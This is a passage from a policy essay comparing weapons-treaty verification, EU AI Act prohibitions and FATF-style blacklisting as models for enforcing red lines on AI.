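Much of the remaining evidence came out only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that a UN official told the Security Council in January 2026 that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme. By then the new government had given OPCW teams access to 23 sites. In May the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found, and in July its Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes the OPCW's director-general,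 Sabrina Dallafior, as saying that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Syria says it has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

OPCW inspectors rightly doubted Assad's declaration for years, but they couldn't prove he had a hidden stockpile while he controlled access to the sites. They had more success investigating the attacks, because these left victims, witnesses and samples that he didn't fully control.

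### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. These checks, called safeguards, are based on accounting. A state divides its nuclear industry into areas and reports all the uranium and plutonium that enters or leaves each one. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and review film from cameras. They then calculate how much is missing:

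*missing material* = *opening stock* + *receipts* − *shipments* − *closing stock*.

A plant that begins the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg at the end. If inspectors measure 108 kg, 2 kg is missing.

That doesn't prove theft, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. If a large plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors who checked only the accounts could miss enough plutonium for ten bombs. They therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

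Another weakness of accounting is that it covers only the material and sites inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party in good standing, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they had been inspecting. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol, under which states provide more information and wider access. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

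If inspectors report a breach, the Board of Governors votes on whether the state is in "non-compliance". The Board can then refer the case to the Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions that bind all UN members.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples indicated it had done so several times, and satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold the resulting waste. When the IAEA demanded access to the sites in early 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

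North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ran out. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, claiming that it had only one day of notice left. The Board referred the case to the Council again, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. The Council imposed sanctions in 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb, and North Korea has tested five more since.

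The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months. The deterrence condition was only half met, because the chance of detection was high but the chance of punishment was low. Sanctions in 1993 might not have stopped North Korea either, but they would at least have come before it had a bomb.

### What inspectors could see in Iran

In June 2025 IAEA inspectors had a good estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is not far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. They put the stock at 440.9 kg, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock could supply about ten after further enrichment.

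Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it. The day before the attack, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th but never got there. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or condition. Satellite images show vehicles moving near a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran stores enriched uranium, but they can't show what is inside.

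Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites later in 2025, Radio Farda reported that November. But a new war began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, and in September the IAEA could visit only the Bushehr power plant. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, a confidential IAEA report from November 2026 says the agency can't conclude that Iran has not diverted declared material. The agency doesn't know whether Iran has diverted any, and isn't accusing it of doing so. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) makes the same distinction, and notes that the figure of 440.9 kg of uranium is an estimate for one day in June 2025 rather than a current inventory. If Iran moved some of the uranium soon after the bombing, the IAEA may have no record of where it went.

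The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had identified no repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025. But 440.9 kg of uranium fits in a few dozen canisters, which are much easier to hide than a construction site.

Iran says it is still meeting its obligations. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war has definitively ended and Iran's conditions are met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also suggested the IAEA wanted to inspect the sites to find out how well the American weapons had worked. There is no public evidence for that, but a state under attack has an obvious reason not to let foreigners assess the damage, and the IAEA acknowledges that the strikes created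 an unprecedented situation. Bombing may delay a weapons programme, but it also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. By then Iran was already under UN sanctions again. The Council had lifted them after a nuclear deal in 2015, on terms that would bring them back automatically after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. Iran's supporters therefore couldn't use a veto to stop this "snapback". Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even with the sanctions back, Iran still hasn't let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

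### Do treaties in general achieve their aims?

Three treaties are a small sample, and statistical work on treaties is mostly discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on treaties between more than two countries. The team searched 11 databases, read through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect, Steven Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to be pooled in a meta-analysis. In Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, Hoffman said the analysis covered 53 treaties.

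The studies measured outcomes as different as tariffs and torture. To combine them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. A high value means the effect stands out clearly from chance, but not necessarily that it is large.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

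The researchers also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: rules on sharing information, bodies that monitor the parties, procedures for complaints, and enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties of this kind are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

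That advice is stronger than the evidence. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the other 28 treaties had any, and these included all the security treaties. Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement therefore rests on two environmental treaties, which might have worked for some other reason. The analysis included no enforced weapons ban, so it can't show how enforcement affects one.

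It also can't show that weapons bans fail. A security treaty may prevent a few rare and secret events, and weapons that were never built are hard to count in a statistical study. Governments also choose which treaties to join, so differences between members and non-members may partly predate the treaty.

Studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may change what governments regard as normal before the text has full legal force. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the negotiations did not cause the improvement.

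### Why do states comply?

In the 1990s, two groups of scholars drew opposite lessons from states' compliance with treaties, and their arguments still frame the debate. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states tend to keep their agreements and that many breaches are not deliberate. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or its circumstances may change. They therefore argued that governments should treat a breach as a problem to solve together, by clarifying the rules, helping the state that falls short, and making every state's conduct more visible. They dismissed sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy".

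They call the tendency to comply a background assumption, because nobody can measure a general rate of compliance. They ask, for example, how a researcher should count Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia when it invaded Iran and Kuwait. But they offer reasons for the assumption. A state needn't sign a treaty that is against its interests, and it can shape the terms during negotiations. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it as a matter of routine, and any official who proposes to violate it has to persuade the others.

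Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that good compliance may only mean that treaties require little beyond what governments already do. Governments avoid agreements that they expect to break, so their compliance record is weak evidence of how they would behave under a demanding treaty.

They think the important measure of a treaty is its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the values they choose, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if a country responds to cheating by abandoning the treaty for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even if one violation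 ended the treaty forever, the two countries couldn't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

### Testing both explanations

The worst breaches of the three weapons treaties were deliberate. Soviet leaders understood the ban on biological weapons and could have complied just by closing factories. Syria dropped chlorine, which has many lawful uses, but the treaty clearly bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon. North Korea knew what it had declared. Chayes and Chayes could answer that they wrote about the usual breach. But one determined state can make a red line against weapons of mass destruction fail, so it matters less that the typical offender means well.

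Their account does fit many smaller failures. Russia and the United States destroyed their chemical weapons late because the work was difficult. Foreign governments helped Russia pay for its destruction plants, the OPCW kept monitoring, and both countries finished without any threat of sanctions. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The IAEA's Board criticised it but did not refer it to the Security Council, and the matter ended there. In August 2026 delegates at the biological weapons talks discovered that an old request for reports "biannually" could mean twice a year or every two years in English, and they settled the question by checking the versions in the other five official languages.

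Syria fits Chayes and Chayes better after 2024 than before. The new government says it wants to destroy the remaining weapons, but its institutions are weak and it has to deal with mined sites. It has been asking for the trained specialists and equipment it needs. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that the Syrian delegation also asked for a timetable for ending the special measures against Syria. Specialists and equipment would have achieved little under Assad, because he wanted to keep the weapons.

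Downs and colleagues better explain the other parties' good record. Most of them never had a biological or nuclear weapons programme, so the treaties required them to give up very little. Even the chemical treaty may have changed less than the 72,304 tonnes of destroyed chemicals suggest. In 1985 the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. The treaty probably made both countries go further and accept outside inspection, but they had already started to give up the weapons.

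Their argument should also account for the deep concessions states have sometimes made in return for rewards. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union in exchange for aid, compensation and assurances that others would respect its borders. Russia's later invasions have made such offers less convincing.

The tariff example also suggests why trade treaties may do so well. When one country breaks a trade deal, its partner can raise its own tariffs again. This punishment is quick, needs no UN vote and wins the support of local manufacturers. A weapons ban has no comparable response, because few governments would answer a gas attack by making nerve gas. Governments have to punish the offender by other means, such as trade sanctions or bombing, which cost more and divide allies.

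A treaty to stop training the most powerful AI models would be deep for the United States and China, since both are building them now. The good compliance record of shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of whether either country would comply.

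## What have binding bans on AI practices achieved?

The EU AI Act has two advantages over the weapons treaties. It applies directly to companies, and authorities can fine an offender without asking the Security Council. Article 5 of the Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025, and legislators added two more in 2026. News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to report any fine or order for breaking Article 5. Foreign coverage could easily miss a small national case, though it would probably include a large one.

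### The banned practices

The original eight bans, in plain words, cover:

- *Manipulation:* using subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that is likely to cause significant harm.
- *Exploiting weakness:* doing the same by taking advantage of someone's age, disability or poverty.
- *Social scoring:* rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did.
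- *Predicting crime from personality:* judging whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their traits.
- *Face scraping:* building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- *Emotion recognition* at work and in education.
- *Sorting by body data:* using faces or other biometric data to deduce someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality.
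- *Live facial recognition* by police in public places, with exceptions.

The two additions concern AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

Like UNESCO's two prohibitions, most of these bans restrict what people with power may do to others. None of the five red lines from the Beijing scientists is on the list. The EU manages those dangers through its rules for general-purpose models, the versatile systems behind chatbots and AI agents, rather than through prohibitions. Developers of the most advanced models must "address" risks such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

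Exceptions also weaken some of the bans. The EU AI Act lets police use live facial recognition where it is "strictly necessary" for certain purposes, including finding a kidnapped or missing person, preventing a terrorist attack and locating a suspect (quoted in Dallmeier's *New EU guidelines on prohibited AI practices under the EU AI Act*). Someone has to judge necessity each time, but a red line is supposed to rule out such case-by-case judgments. The ban on face scraping has no such exception.

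### How a phrase becomes a test

The ban on emotion recognition covers AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Two days after the bans took effect, the Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which answer questions an employer might have about this wording, such as whether tiredness is an emotion or whether a shop's customers count as people at work.

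Under the guidelines, an inspector would ask whether the system uses biometric data such as a face or voice, whether it infers an emotion, and whose emotion it is. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the ban protects workers but not customers, and that pain and fatigue count as physical states rather than emotions. The inspector would then check whether the exception applies. Forsal.pl's *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?*, a Polish guide for employers, warns that neither measuring productivity nor looking for burnout in people's faces qualifies as a safety reason. The table shows how these rules apply to five systems.

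| System | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scores call-centre workers' voices for impatience | Yes | It infers workers' emotions |
| The same software, used only on the callers | No | Callers are customers |
| A camera that warns a driver who is getting drowsy | No | Fatigue is not an emotion |
| A camera that looks for burnout in office workers' faces | Yes | The safety exception doesn't cover this |
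| A personal training tool whose results never reach the personnel department | Probably not | The results can't affect the person's job |

Article 5's ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data is far more precise than "unduly" or "substantially" in the Beijing statement, but an employer can still get around it. For example, a call centre could rank its workers by how angry their callers sound. The ban would seem not to apply, because the software infers only customers' emotions, but the workers would be under much the same pressure. Software that searches the wording of staff emails for anger also appears lawful under Article 5, because wording is not biometric data.

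The guidelines are soft law. A Commission official quoted by ThePrint called them "not legally binding", and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the Act provides the obligation, the guidelines provide much of the precision, and the parties have delegated final interpretation to a court. Few international agreements come close to this combination.

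This ban covers police forces only as employers. Bouchagiar's *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque* recounts that the European Parliament wanted an unconditional ban on police use of emotion recognition. The final Act only classes such systems as high-risk, and the EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. Until then, the main limits on police using AI to read a suspect's emotions are data protection law and criminal procedure.

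### Who can punish a breach

National authorities enforce most of the bans. Ireland has 15 such authorities, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), coordinated by a new office that a 2026 law established. The Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for certain systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. It would therefore deal with the maker of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, while a Danish authority would deal with a Danish call centre that misused voice software.

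The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €7 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €3 million could owe at most €210,000. If its banned product earned €1 million in profit a year, the company could pay the maximum fine and keep €790,000 of one year's profit.

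For such a company, being unable to sell its product matters more than the fine. National authorities can remove unsafe AI products from the EU market entirely (Euronews, 2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of full enforcement. He told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-off penalty (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

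### Why nobody seems to have paid a fine

Denmark has come closest to enforcing Article 5. In September 2026, its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

The Commission has been more active, but under rules other than the bans. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information under the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests were about safety, security, training data and copyright. In January the Commission opened an investigation into X after sexual deepfakes made with its AI tool, Grok, spread on the platform. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law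 on online platforms, because the AI Act did not yet ban such tools.

Compliance may explain some of this silence. A possible 7% fine gives a large employer's lawyers good reason to reject emotion-recognition software, and a supplier that drops the feature leaves regulators nothing to investigate. But several of the banned practices were probably rare in Europe already, and companies that never scored anyone's social conduct had nothing to change.

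Narrow wording probably explains more. Forsal.pl's *Nawet 35 mln euro kary za AI* points out that an authority must show that the particular system, as used, meets every condition of the ban. It can't punish a company just because a feature is called "emotion recognition". To punish manipulation, it must connect a technique to a distorted decision and that decision to significant harm.

The authorities were also late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name them, and the EU acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, that national governance had been delayed. The AI Office began enforcement only in August 2026, with 38 extra staff, according to AP's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026). For comparison, the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million within eight months of the EU's general data protection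 law taking effect in 2018. The AI bans have applied for 22 months, and authorities have had a legal basis to fine offenders for 16. But the French authority was already 40 years old, while many countries had to give the AI work to new or unprepared bodies.

Breaches are hard to notice too. A call-centre worker may not know that software is scoring her voice. If she finds out and the system falls within the AI Office's remit, she can use its complaints tool, but she has to identify herself. A separate channel allows anonymous reports, but it is meant for people with a professional link to AI providers.

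With millions of employers in 27 countries, it would be surprising if none had broken any of the bans in almost two years. Slow authorities and breaches that are hard to find or prove are therefore a more likely explanation than full compliance.

Political pressure could keep fines rare even once the authorities are ready. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Such threats reduce the chance that a detected violation is punished, which is part of the deterrence condition. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisers, thought the first three to six months would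 "set the tone for years".

### Adding a red line in eleven months

The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 show that legislators can quickly extend a binding list when they want to. The Grok scandal broke in January. In March, member states added a ban on sexual deepfakes to a bill already under negotiation, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*). Parliament and the member states agreed on the text in May, and it became law in July. The original bans took almost four years from proposal to application.

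This speed had unusual causes. The bill's main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems before they took effect in August, so governments had a deadline, and the four governments that threatened to block the bill had leverage. Few politicians wanted to defend apps that undress people in photographs. A ban on something profitable and respectable would have met more resistance. The Commission can add systems to the high-risk list by itself, but adding a ban requires new legislation, which Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews is "much slower than innovation".

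The new rules also cover general image generators, which can make forbidden pictures as easily as permitted ones. Legislators restricted the sale and supply of these systems in the EU rather than banning the capability. A company may not sell or supply a system that is intended to make such material. Nor may it do so if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include filters, cleaned training data and ways to detect abuse.

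This is a red line for an app built to undress people, but it is closer to ordinary risk management for a general image generator. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A generator could therefore occasionally produce a forbidden image and remain lawful, provided its maker had good protections and corrected the failures it learned of.

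The ban is harder to apply to open-source models, since users can change them after release. Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that the ban could reach too far, and argued that developers who take proper precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse. The final text partly addresses this by taking account of how a developer releases a system and not holding the developer responsible for results that require significant technical modification. But a filter that anyone can remove by deleting one line of code would probably not be a sufficient precaution.

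Users break the new ban only if they set out to make the forbidden material. Private individuals acting for personal reasons are largely outside the Act, so national criminal law would apply to a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph. The ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception for people with a legal right to handle such material, including those who test whether a system complies. Without that exception, testers could commit an offence by finding a system that does not comply.

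Again, companies must comply with a ban before the official explanation of its terms is final. On the day the new rules took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines, including an explanation of "reasonable and adequate", and invited comments until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

### A treaty that leaves the bans to its parties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, took a different approach in its Framework Convention on AI. The treaty is open to countries outside Europe, and the United States, Britain and the EU all signed it on the first day. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

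The convention does not list banned practices. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can therefore comply by banning a use outright or by assessing the matter carefully and banning nothing.

Nobody can fine a party for breaking the convention. Parties report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done, and each must set up its own oversight. A party can apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks those companies pose through other suitable measures. The convention is binding, but it is imprecise about red lines and delegates very little authority.

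The convention's loose terms made it easier for countries with different laws to sign. It might still lead to bans, because governments have to assess whether a ban is needed, and campaigners can demand to see the assessment. But any ban, and any penalty for breaking it, would come from a country's own law.

### Soldiers, spies and foreign companies

The AI Act does not apply to AI used for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, this holds even if the system was made for civilians. An intelligence service could therefore run live facial recognition in a railway station without breaching Article 5, while a police force using the same system would have to comply with it. The Council of Europe's convention lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, though these must still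 respect international law, and it excludes national defence altogether.

Both instruments therefore leave out lethal autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear launches, which appear on two of the four lists of proposed red lines, as well as many of the surveillance programmes that people fear most. Even if the two European texts had applied in the United States, they would have given little support to Anthropic's two exceptions in its dispute with the Pentagon.

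The AI Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, as Mobile World Live's *EU forges ahead with controversial AI laws* notes. A laboratory in Paris may build and test a system that it could not lawfully sell in France. The exemption makes sense for banned uses, which cause harm once people are exposed to them, but it would defeat a ban on a capability that is dangerous inside the laboratory.

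Foreign companies have to obey the Act if they supply AI systems in the EU or if people use the systems' output there. But the Act's bans on supply cover the EU market, so a European company that sells emotion-recognition software only to employers on other continents does not appear to break them.

Fines can be hard to collect from the operator of an undressing app, who may be anonymous, live outside the EU and have no assets there. The Commission seems to have anticipated this. On 2 December it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta, under the Digital Services Act, what they were doing to stop the spread of such apps. Those companies have a lot to lose in Europe, and they can make an app hard to find without knowing who runs it.

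## Can a non-binding standard carry penalties?

When the Commission questioned app stores about undressing apps, it pressured companies that have more to lose than the offender. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the standards against money laundering, has used banks in much the same way for years. It can't fine anyone, yet many governments have rewritten their laws to get off its lists. Several researchers and former officials now want an AI body modeled on the FATF.

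### How a listing becomes a cost

In the 1980s the United States made money laundering a crime. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse explains that American officials didn't want to act alone because their banks would have been at a disadvantage against foreign banks with looser rules, and criminals could have moved their money abroad. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, therefore created the FATF at its 1989 summit, with a short paragraph in the leaders' declaration. The FATF started with 16 members.

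The FATF soon issued forty recommendations on what governments should put into national law, and it has revised them several times. For example, the law should require banks to find out who their customers are, check risky ones more closely and report suspicious payments. The recommendations don't legally bind anyone, but a bank that breaks the national law based on them can be fined.

Governments then review each other. About every ten years, a team of experts compares a country's laws with the recommendations and visits to see how they work in practice. The team grades the country on each recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and separately on whether its system is effective. A country with too many failing grades can be listed, but first gets time to improve.

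The FATF updates its two lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses and have agreed to a plan to fix them. Countries on the black list aren't cooperating, and the FATF asks members to make their banks apply extra checks. In the worst cases it asks for countermeasures, such as limits on transactions, though Julia Morse says that in practice it has done so only against North Korea and Iran.

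A grey-listing costs a country money, even though it forbids no payments, because banks have to decide which customers are risky and face penalties if they get it wrong. Julia Morse puts the fines for poor checks in 2021 at close to $2 billion, and mentions a $1.1 billion penalty for Standard Chartered over money laundering and sanctions breaches. A customer's country is one of the easiest signs of risk to use, and banks can look it up on the FATF's list. They may then ask for more documents, delay payments, raise their charges or close accounts. Bankers in the listed country often lobby their own government for stricter regulation.

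### Have the lists changed laws?

In September 2001 the UN Security Council issued a binding order that all states criminalise the financing of terrorism, but many of the laws that followed had large gaps. By Julia Morse's count, about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009. The FATF began its current system of lists in February 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had strong laws. The FATF's non-binding standard, backed by the penalty of being listed, seems to have achieved more than the Security Council's order, which carried no penalty.

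The count alone can't prove that the lists caused the change, since governments were also under pressure from the United States and getting more help with drafting. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Julia Morse (2019) proposes a testable mechanism in which banks and investors pull back from a listed country and the loss of capital pushes its government to comply. She studied 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, ten of them grey-listed, and found that listing reduced bank inflows by around 15 to 16%.

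Market pressure was not always enough. Turkey moved so slowly that the FATF threatened to suspend its membership, and Julia Morse thinks this threat was part of the reason Turkey changed its law.

The largest estimate of the financial cost comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Grey-listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the listing from other factors. They started with 2,842 candidate variables, including interest rates, credit ratings and combinations of these. An algorithm selected the variables that best predicted either capital flows or grey-listing, and the researchers then controlled for all the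 selected variables in an ordinary regression.

They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. A country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows per quarter. The true figure could plausibly be from 4.6% to 10.5%, and the estimate fell to 4.8% when they looked only one quarter either side of the announcement. Fewer than 1% of their observations came from a listing period, so a few unusual cases could have strongly affected the estimate. Inflows recovered after the initial drop.

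A newer Inter-American Development Bank paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates that grey-listing has a smaller effect, cutting inflows by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million per quarter for the same country. The paper tries to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the review, which probably explains part of the difference. It also finds that only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

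Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether markets enforce FATF standards. In later work, they found no significant link between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They point out that banks have to consult many competing lists and can buy detailed reports on individual customers, so a country's FATF status adds little information. In their view, governments comply because they expect a listing to hurt, despite poor evidence that it does.

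The most direct evidence is a 2016 study of messages on SWIFT, the network that banks use to arrange international transfers, which found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments. A listing therefore probably costs smaller economies something, but nobody knows how much. Even if the actual loss would be small, a government that expects a large one may change its laws. A new AI body would not have the FATF's reputation, and governments would soon learn to ignore it if its first few listings cost them nothing.

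### Paper laws, poor countries and powerful ones

A country can pass a law without applying it. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that lower inflows show that banks react to a listing, but don't show whether criminals launder less money. They cite research arguing that listings can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still cost them money. Case-Ruchala and Nance likewise argue that governments adopt the standards but fail to make sure banks follow them. The FATF has responded by giving more weight to results in the round of reviews that began in late 2025.

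The same thing could easily happen with AI. A government could pass a law that is as good on paper as any other country's, requiring safety tests for every advanced model, and then give the regulator three employees and no computers.

Much of the harm from the FATF's system also falls on poor countries. Julia Morse calls the system "very unequal", because a small club writes the rules and expects everyone else to follow them. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the drop in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies. When banks leave a country because it is risky and earns them little, they hurt people such as migrants sending wages home, who had no say in the country's financial regulation. In 2024 the FATF changed its listing criteria to put less pressure on the poorest countries.

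Powerful states have had an easier time, although the FATF has listed some of its own members, including Greece and Turkey. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners. Anonymous American companies were a well-known way to hide money, but a country needs many failing grades to qualify for listing, and the United States did well on most other recommendations. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the US Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's requests.

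### An AI body on the same model

Shlomit Wagman, who helped design and evaluate the FATF's standards, thinks its basic approach would suit AI. In a Fortune article, Wagman (2026) admits the system is "far from perfect" but says it changed behaviour at scale without decades of treaty ratification. She credits a coalition wide enough to make evasion expensive.

The most developed recent version comes from Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. In a Foreign Affairs article of 3 December, Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI for now. He proposes a standards body that governments could create within months through a summit or ministerial declaration. Like the FATF, it would assess governments and leave companies to national regulators. It would certify countries that meet its standards, publicly name those that don't, and ask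 members to trade AI technology only with certified countries.

Its standards could include red lines, such as a ban on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could also require outside safety tests and allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process. Trager wants the body to update its standards quickly after incidents, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

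Members could refuse to sell advanced chips, cloud services and the most capable models to a country that falls short of the standard. They could also refuse to buy AI products whose supply chains run through that country. Trager lists some of the countries with something to withhold. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Germany supplies sophisticated optics, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan provide materials for chip production.

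Trager says it would be easy to verify that a country has adopted the standards, because laws are public. Nobody would need to send inspectors to California to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. But this checks only what is on paper, a limitation that has been the FATF system's greatest weakness. To show what actually happens, he suggests that suppliers of computing power could share data on its use and leading developers could agree to report directly to the body. Such data would matter more than the text of the laws, but companies would resist this kind of check more strongly.

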